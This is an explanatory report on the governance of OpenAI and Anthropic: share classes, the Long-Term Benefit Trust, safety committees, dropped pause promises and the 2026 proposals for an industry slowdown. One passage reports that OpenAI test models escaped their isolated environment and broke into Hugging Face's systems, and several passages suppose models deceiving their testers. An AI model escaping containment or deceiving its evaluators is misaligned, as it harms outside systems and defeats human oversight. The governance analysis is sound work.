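Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued to remove Altman and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the value of the claim at $150 billion. When the attorneys general allowed the restructuring, Musk's lawyer said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). In May 2026 a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. As in the *Moelis* case, the decision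 was about timing, and no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose.

With that case dismissed, the two states are the main outside enforcers, and some of OpenAI's critics think the states may supervise it more closely than before. Not For Private Gain gives two reasons. An attorney general once had to show that directors had breached a broad duty to the mission, but can now point to a specific broken condition, such as a missing public report. Supervision has also become routine, because Foundation directors must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and company executives must be available four times a year. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent.

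The states have already shown some power by getting OpenAI to abandon its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no comparable outside enforcer to support them.

Under the old structure, the mission took priority over profit in every decision, including lobbying and the choice of products. The states let OpenAI drop both the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor may care less about AI or lack the staff to question a technical judgement. If neither state acts, the public has no right to enforce the conditions. The new arrangement seems easier to enforce on the matters it covers, but it covers fewer matters than the old one.

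A public listing would be another test. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 and said it had not decided on timing (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). By September, reports suggested it would list in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's Class N rights do not expire when the company lists. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

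### What the safety committee has done

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter provided some such evidence at the Musk trial, where he testified that the committee had formally asked for two releases to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. He did not say how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so they may have been far easier to accept than a long halt.

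In a more serious case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about these warnings. A power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because the models were still unreleased.

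OpenAI later paused some training and testing of its model Astra, whose hacking abilities were approaching the level OpenAI calls critical, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It can therefore interrupt development when management agrees. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to stop further development if a model reaches critical capability in certain fields. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to comply with California and European law, which omits this requirement. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the second framework, so the requirement to stop development has less legal force than the commitments in that framework.

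The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff for overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

### Whether the Foundation could order a long halt

The Foundation could probably keep a finished model off the market for a few months. Stopping the training of more capable models for a year would be much harder, especially if Altman opposed it. For example, testers might find that a model in training deceives them, and the committee might want to stop all such training for a year, at a cost to the company of $10 billion.

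If the company argued that the committee's powers covered only releases, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to order the halt. Those directors would find it harder to dismiss a chief executive who refused to comply. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The higher threshold would protect Altman from a narrowly divided board, though it would not have kept him in his job in 2023, when all three outside directors voted against him.

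Replacing the company's board would require most of the Foundation's directors to act against a board on which they also sit. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. It later appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its own board and the safety committee. The Foundation says he will only observe the company's board. That appears to satisfy Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board, but California's version refers to a "current" director, so Christiano may not count because he was new. Unless others have left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors serve on both boards. Kolter and Christiano could press for a halt more independently, but they could not replace the company's directors by themselves.

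The Foundation also has much more money at stake than it once did. It owns 23% of the company, so it would bear $2.3 billion of the $10 billion cost, compared with about $200 million under the old 2% stake. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) sets out the Foundation's plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would be more than twice that minimum. The larger stake should make the Foundation less willing to order the halt, as Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula implies.

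The warrant adds to this pressure. It gives the Foundation extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. A tenfold rise requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If a halt eliminated one year of growth, the price would have to rise by about 17.9% in each of the other 14 years. That difference is small enough that the warrant alone should not determine whether the company halts, and an accident that ruined the company would make the warrant worthless.

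Employees might again threaten to leave, and a planned listing would give them a financial reason to do so, as the share sale did in 2023. The July statement on pacing suggests that some staff might support a halt, particularly if rivals also stopped. If OpenAI stopped alone, engineers who wanted to keep building could move to a competitor.

Microsoft could also continue without OpenAI for some time. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until somebody verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services. OpenAI already spends more than it earns, so during a long halt it would have to ask investors for money without new models to show them. The Foundation's shares let it choose who runs OpenAI, but they don't oblige anyone to finance the company.

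## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and founders who hold the general vote

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a mission guardian, elects most of Anthropic's directors, much as the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's. The trust has no financial stake in the company, whereas the Foundation received 26% of OpenAI in the 2025 restructuring. Unlike Altman at OpenAI, Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

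### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. Classes T and F each consist of a single share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
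| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes directors who form a board majority | None |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The general vote decides proposals put to all shareholders and elects every director the trust does not choose. The founders hold a fixed 50.1% of this vote, much as the Ford family holds a fixed 40% at Ford. Anthropic could double its Class A shares without reducing the founders' percentage (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

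The founders' financial stake is much smaller. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. A charitable fund that Anthropic set up holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, so the founders' combined 1.68 billion shares come to about 10%. Their control gap is therefore at least 40 percentage points, close to that of Alphabet's founders.

The gap will widen if the seven founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares. A safety halt that cost Anthropic $10 billion would now cost them about $1 billion in total. After the donations it would cost them about $200 million, though they might still care about the value of the donated shares. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote.

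Some of Anthropic's largest investors have no general vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, all in Class N shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so someone who bought Amazon's shares could gain votes that Amazon doesn't have.

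These companies can't remove a cautious chief executive, but several of them supply Anthropic's chips and computing power. Zinner explains that their contracts give them rights their shares do not, such as control over when Anthropic can draw certain loans. That doesn't mean any supplier has used these rights to press Anthropic. Still, Microsoft's offer of jobs and computers helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023, even though Microsoft had no vote on it.

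### Who elects the directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The general vote, which the founders control, fills three, and the trust fills three more by itself. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but nobody can take or lose that seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

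The committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies controlled by a single holder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because of the trust's power over the board. The exemption allowed a founder to help vet one of the trust's own directors.

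Many descriptions of Anthropic credit the trust with four seats but omit this condition, which would matter most in a close dispute. For example, suppose a new model has deceived its testers, and the three directors from the general vote want to release it while the trust's three want to hold it back. If the seventh director favours release, the trust loses by four votes to three, and replacing its own three directors would not change that. If the seventh favours delay, the founders lose and can't use their 50.1% to remove that director.

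An empty seat would also help the founders. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, the chief executive broke tied board votes unless he had a conflict of interest (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Dario Amodei would therefore have decided a three-to-three vote.

Four directors acting together could dismiss Dario Amodei as CEO, a threat that Zuckerberg and Musk do not face. To get the job back, he would need either directors to change their minds or the trust to end. He would probably keep his seat on the board, because the founders' votes fill it.

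The trust has no direct control over a model. Popular AI reports that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with a decision would have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

It is also unclear when a decision must reach the board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law said he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that gives the board the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Without such a rule, management can release a model before the directors have discussed it. OpenAI's safety committee has a narrower power, since it can stop only releases, but it can use that power without replacing anyone.

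### Who chooses the trustees

The trustees appoint new members by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating committee. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, so a trustee who falls out with the others could lose the position within a year.

Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic went public. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October.

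Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks this group looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). None of the four made their name in AI safety. The first trustees, in 2023, included an AI safety specialist, Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. A former central banker may be better than a researcher at resisting pressure from a powerful chief executive, but would depend more on others to explain why a test result is alarming.

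Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees have no shares that would lose value during a halt, so they have one less reason to avoid it, but they also have no financial reason to avoid a wasteful one. Fried and Reiter make this complaint about guardians in general.

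Ben & Jerry's independent directors also chose their own successors but still lost their seats. Anthropic's trustees have a stronger position because they elect directors who can dismiss the chief executive. But outsiders know little about who could hold the trustees to their purpose. In early October 2026, the trust's governing agreement and a separate voting agreement were still private. Loops thought the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

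### When founders disagree or leave

The company that holds the Class F share has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, another co-founder, is not a member. Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

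A majority of the founders still at the company decides how to cast the share's votes. With all seven present, Dario Amodei needs three others to agree. This differs in an important way from Meta and SpaceX, where one person's change of mind is enough to change the vote. The check depends on the founders' willingness to oppose a colleague, and two of the seven are siblings.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose 60% of the Class A votes support a proposal. The founders' share then adds 60% of its own votes in favour, so the total in favour is

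0.6 × 49.9% + 0.6 × 50.1% = 60%

In effect, the Class A shareholders decide. If the founders deadlocked over a director who favoured caution, the choice would fall to investors, who may be less patient.

The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders at the company. The Class A shareholders would then control the general vote. This works as a sunset clause, but it depends on founders leaving rather than on a date, and they could stay for decades.

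KSL reports that Anthropic will adopt a staggered board at that point. This would slow a hostile investor who bought most of the Class A shares. Such an investor would also still face the trust's directors. The Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so the trustees' independence will matter more in 2046 than it does now.

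### How the structure changed from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023 and planned to give it control of a majority of board seats within four years, in stages tied to dates and funding totals (Longterm Wiki). Early on, the trust controlled one of five seats and was due to control three. An unspecified supermajority of shareholders could change the trust, according to The Information.

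*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized that last detail because the terms were unpublished and Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The same objection would apply to any safety promise with an unknown escape clause, because outsiders can't judge how much the promise is worth.

Some readers thought "powerless" went too far. They argued that an American president's veto is a real power even though two-thirds of Congress can override it. Others replied that a veto gives a president little power when the other party holds two-thirds of the seats and votes together. The trust's power therefore depended on the size of the supermajority needed to override it and on how easily the members of that supermajority could act together.

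The critics soon got part of the answer by requesting Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware, though the trust agreement stayed private. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* says the voting thresholds for changing the trust were the only new information in the charter that was moderately important, and calls it slightly reassuring that the charter contained nothing worse.

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, more than a year ahead of the deadline. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected a majority. The majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, whom the trust had appointed, resigned in May. The trust had still not filled his seat in early October, so its directors held three of the six occupied seats, and Dario Amodei could break a tie.

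During that vacancy, Anthropic prepared to give its founders extra votes, which the company's leaders had never had before. People familiar with the plan said it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. A huge sale of new stock was about to reduce that percentage.

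KSL reports that Anthropic told investors its co-founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A practical argument for the Class F share is that without it, public investors would have elected three directors and could have passed proposals against the trust's wishes. The founders also understand the technology far better than most trustees or fund managers, and they accepted the trust's majority when they could have tried to weaken it before the listing.

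But Anthropic could have insulated itself from investors without giving the founders control. It could have given the 50.1% vote to the trust, or required the founders and the trust to agree on how to cast it. Either option would have left the founders with less power. The chosen design gives two groups a say, which guards against a failure of either one but risks a stalemate.

### Who can abolish the trust

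The threshold most often reported for changing the trust is 85% of the votes. It comes from an earlier charter, which also allowed a second route that included the holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock (Longterm Wiki). Any group with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked a change by the 85% route.

The figure appears to be out of date. NPR reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. The September 2026 charter, which Anthropic replaced when it listed, had no clause that let shareholders override the trust. It allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several share classes.

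Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, similarly told NPR that in a fight over delaying a model, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". The claim is therefore well supported, but the accounts don't establish whether the founders need the employees' support. If the Class F share counts towards the shareholder majority, the founders' 50.1% would be enough. If the employees' Class E shares vote separately, the employees could refuse to back the founders. Popular AI says Class E votes cover specified protections, which fits the second reading.

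The power to end the trust has shifted from investors to founders, which matters if either group objects to an expensive halt. In June, a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust, and the scholars Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's for that reason (Fortune, 2026). Public investors now can't use this "kill switch" unless every founder agrees.

Four founders can decide a general vote, but ending the trust requires unanimity, so a single dissenter can preserve it. If ending the trust also requires a charter amendment, Delaware law would normally require the board to propose it, which gives the directors elected by the trust a chance to refuse. A mechanism in the trust agreement might avoid that step.

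Abolishing the trust would not change Anthropic's legal purpose. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the Class T share passed to someone else. Anthropic is also better protected than xAI was against quietly dropping its public benefit status, because the board would have to propose the change and the founders don't elect most of the board. If the founders removed the trust first, Anthropic would lose that protection.

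### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. It contained the company's best-known safety promise, which was to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever competitors did and at a potentially enormous cost.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under it, Anthropic promises to set public goals for safety and report regularly on risk, and expects to delay mainly when it leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is serious. Kaplan, one of the seven founders, defended the change by arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if rivals carried on.

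Another argument for the change, made by the blog Parallax, is that a fixed limit gave Anthropic a reason to misreport how close it was to that limit. A company that must stop at a certain test score has an incentive to design a test that is less likely to make it stop. But a company that publishes its risks and keeps the right to continue has given up the most valuable part of the promise. Anthropic is most likely to want to break a promise to pause when it is level with its rivals, which is also when the new policy requires the least of it.

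The policy's own amendment rules allowed the company to do this. Under those rules, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, the board approved them, and the company consulted the trust, which had no veto. The change came seven weeks before the trust's directors became a majority of the board, so they could not have blocked it without the votes of other directors. The trustees' advice is not public, and they may well have agreed with Kaplan.

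Anthropic's pause promise would have been a commitment if changing it had required the trustees' consent. It did not, and the promise lasted less than two and a half years, while Google's promise not to build AI weapons lasted more than six and a half. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it did when it delayed pretraining later in 2026, but management could have chosen not to delay.

### Mythos and the defence department

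In early April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic made a real sacrifice by withholding its most capable product from most customers. The size of that sacrifice is hard to judge, because the selected organisations could pay for access, the restriction won Anthropic a good deal of goodwill, and a developer short of computing power loses less by limiting demand.

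The chief executive and the safety officer have generally made release decisions under the scaling policy, with reports going to the board and the trust before a launch. *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai) adds that the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trustees would therefore have had a chance to comment on Mythos, but there is no public sign that they asked for the restriction. The restriction also took effect about a week before their directors became a majority of the board.

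The dispute with the US defence department imposed a burden that Anthropic did not choose. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by sanctioning Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. These laws are meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of government systems. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the department's designation of the company was unlawful retaliation (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

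Dario Amodei announced the refusal in February. It is not publicly known whether the board voted on it or the trustees had any part. The blog thesythesis.ai is right that special shares protect a company only from other shareholders. A government that is also a customer can punish a safety decision without owning any stock. But the blog exaggerates when it concludes that the Pentagon "captured the mission before Wall Street had a chance", since Anthropic kept to its refusal and won in court.

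Within about six weeks, Anthropic's managers gave up some sales, defied a powerful customer and withdrew an expensive promise. They made all three decisions before the Class F share existed and before the trust's directors formed a majority. The decisions are considerable evidence about the managers but weak evidence about how the present structure would work, because nobody had to use it to overrule anyone.

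### What Anthropic told investors about profit

Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to a passage that Lichtenberg quotes. The registration statement also states the company's purpose as a public benefit corporation, which is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

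Investors can't claim they bought the shares without knowing this, which should make a lawsuit over a costly halt harder to win, on top of the protection Delaware law already gives directors of a public benefit corporation. Google put "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto was not binding. Anthropic's purpose is in its charter, although Ortutay's experts say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

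According to NPR, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks and said it could give "no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate. It was vague about how it would respond to these risks. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks it will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does too. He adds that its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

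Dario Amodei sounded much firmer in a speech on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so lawyers prefer warnings to promises. But neither the prospectus nor the speech specifies a test result that would stop a training run, and the public can't enforce either one.

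### Money and staff after the listing

The sale of shares made a halt easier to afford. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, according to Zinner. Its contracts oblige it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September, nearly all of it for computing. The new money alone could therefore cover a year's commitments, whereas OpenAI would probably have to raise more from its investors. The new money would not cover a halt of several years, since Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period.

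The listing also gave employees more to lose. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, and that each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. If a halt cut the share price by 10%, the employees' holdings would lose about $23 billion in value. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth remained tied to the share price.

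Tallarita expects investors to pressure the company when a safety decision lowers the share price, even though they lack the votes to change the decision. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so much new wealth would raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". OpenAI's employees had a pending share sale in mind when they threatened to leave in 2023. Anthropic's employees have more money at stake and, if Mowshowitz and Tallarita are right, a formal way to help the founders remove the guardian.

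Employees may not vote with the founders. Many joined because of the company's reputation for caution, and a safety team that believed its own test results could side with the trustees against the founders. If ending the trust requires employees' votes, the outcome of a serious dispute might depend on several thousand people who know the models well and whose savings are largely in Anthropic stock.

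## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

A company's charter does not bind its rivals, so a company that slows down alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in a June 2026 essay that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". Four months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

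### From a conditional pause to legal speed limits

The June essay dealt with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic thought a credible pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

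Nobody had built such a system. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, asked every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks no developer paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

The AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

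On 12 September Dario Amodei published his first essay on the subject, which proposed pacing and not a pause. Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models can, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

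- Each leading company gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other is doing.

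Anthropic could take the first step without anyone's permission. The second needs its rivals and probably Washington, and the third needs China.

President Trump at first rejected the calls for regulation. By the time Amodei published his second essay, on 30 November, the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, which is much weaker than requiring them.

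In the November essay, Amodei again rejected a pause but called for legislation on five subjects: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

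This is pacing, because a company could keep training and selling models throughout the waiting period. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block individual training runs or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Blocking one dangerous project is narrower than a pause, which would halt work on more capable models across the industry. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

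### Why companies may race when both would rather slow down

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to slow down or race. If both make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it earns $15 billion and the other earns $4 billion.

Racing also makes an accident more likely, and an accident at either company would hurt both through new laws, lost customers and damage to things their leaders care about. The expected loss to each company is $1 billion if both slow, $5 billion if one races and $8 billion if both race. Subtracting these losses from the earnings gives the following results, in billions of dollars:

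| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows** | Alder 9, Birch 9 | Alder −1, Birch 10 |
| **Alder races** | Alder 10, Birch −1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (9 each) than race together (2 each). Yet Alder does better by racing whether Birch slows (10 against 9) or races (2 against −1). Birch faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 2. Felstead quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors, who call this a collective action problem.

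A small change in the numbers makes cooperation much easier. If the expected loss when one company races were $7 billion instead of $5 billion, racing alone would be worth $8 billion, less than the $9 billion from slowing together. Each company would then want to slow as long as it was sure the other would. Anthropic's June statement implies that it sees its own position this way. If every leading company sees its position the same way, they mainly need reliable information about each other. If the original table is closer to the truth, they also need a way to punish cheating.

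Verification can supply part of that punishment. Suppose both companies promise to slow, and Alder secretly races. With probability p, an inspector discovers this early enough for Birch to race as well. Alder can then expect

2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p

This is less than 9 when p is above 1/8, so even a fairly poor inspector would deter cheating. But the required accuracy rises quickly with the prize. If racing alone would earn Alder $30 billion instead of $15 billion, its result after the expected loss would be 25, and p would have to exceed about 70%. Recursive self-improvement could make the prize that large, because a company that uses a better model to build the next one may turn a small lead into a large one.

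A conditional promise changes the order of the decisions. If Alder promises to slow if Birch slows first, and to race otherwise, Birch can expect $9 billion from slowing and $2 billion from racing. But once Birch has slowed, Alder could gain another $1 billion by racing. Birch therefore has to believe that Alder will keep its promise, which depends on who at Alder can revoke it.

A penalty of slightly more than $1 billion would be enough if Alder's decision-maker cared only about money. A controlling founder may also enjoy winning. If the founder owns a fraction α of Alder and values being first at B, a penalty P on the company deters cheating only when

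P > $1 billion + B/α

If B is $500 million, the penalty must exceed $3 billion for a founder who owns 25% of the company and $11 billion for one who owns 5%. A large control gap therefore makes a founder a less reliable partner in a joint slowdown.

Real negotiations involve more than two companies. If a third company refuses to join, it can keep the danger high for everybody and take customers from the companies that slow down. Each of the others then has more reason to race too.

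### What each company answered

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's September proposals on the day he published them, according to Huamani. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

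| Company | Who spoke | Does that person control it? | What was promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | No, he is one of seven founders who share control of the general vote | Embedded evaluators, a trial 14-day wait and a pretraining delay of at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | No, a nonprofit appoints the board | To start on shared safety work without an exemption, and later embedded assessors |
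| SpaceX | Elon Musk, chief executive | Yes | Agreement in principle |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chair | No, Alphabet's founders hold most of the votes | Agreement in principle, and joint work by OpenAI's account |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Yes | Nothing, he declined |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman, head of its AI division | No, and nobody else does | Nothing, though he called the industry's shift responsible |

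Only Anthropic is known to have specified a number of days in its promise. Hassabis's agreement carries less weight than his reputation suggests, because he had given up running Google DeepMind a month earlier. Koray Kavukcuoglu and Sundar Pichai would have to carry out any slowdown there.

Musk and Zuckerberg both had the voting control to answer the proposals without anyone else's approval, and they gave opposite answers. Zuckerberg cited legal liability and competition, according to Constantin. We therefore can't predict from voting control which choice an executive will make.

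Their business interests don't explain the difference well either. Neither man runs the leading company, and both are spending heavily to catch up. A limit that held every company to the same rate of improvement would keep them behind, which gives both a commercial reason to refuse. Musk had a further reason, because a large block of SpaceX shares he has not yet earned depends on building data centres in space. He may have endorsed the plan because he has worried about AI for years, or because agreeing in principle required nothing of him.

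Musk can change his mind about pacing without anyone's consent, and Zuckerberg can join whenever he likes, so neither man's answer is final. A rival deciding whether to slow down could rely on Musk's word only as far as it could inspect SpaceX and respond in time.

A founder who refuses to coordinate may still accept that the danger is real. In an interview on 18 September, Suleyman said that Zuckerberg, Musk, Altman, Amodei and he himself had all come to take the problem of controlling AI more seriously. If he is right about Zuckerberg, the two founders disagree mainly about whether competitors should make the decision together.

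### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, because it usually raises prices as open price-fixing does.

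A joint pause looks very much like a classic agreement to limit output, since competitors would promise each other not to develop or release products. Pacing looks a little less like one, because the companies would keep selling their models and would agree only to improve them more slowly. Customers could still argue they were paying for a worse product than competition would have given them.

Courts may not accept safety as a defense for an agreement that limits competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic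 and would fall mostly on people who were never their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on the question.

The risk depends on how the companies arrange the slowdown. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause. Its developer stops work on the model and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until somebody has found and fixed the problem. Felstead compares three ways of doing this:

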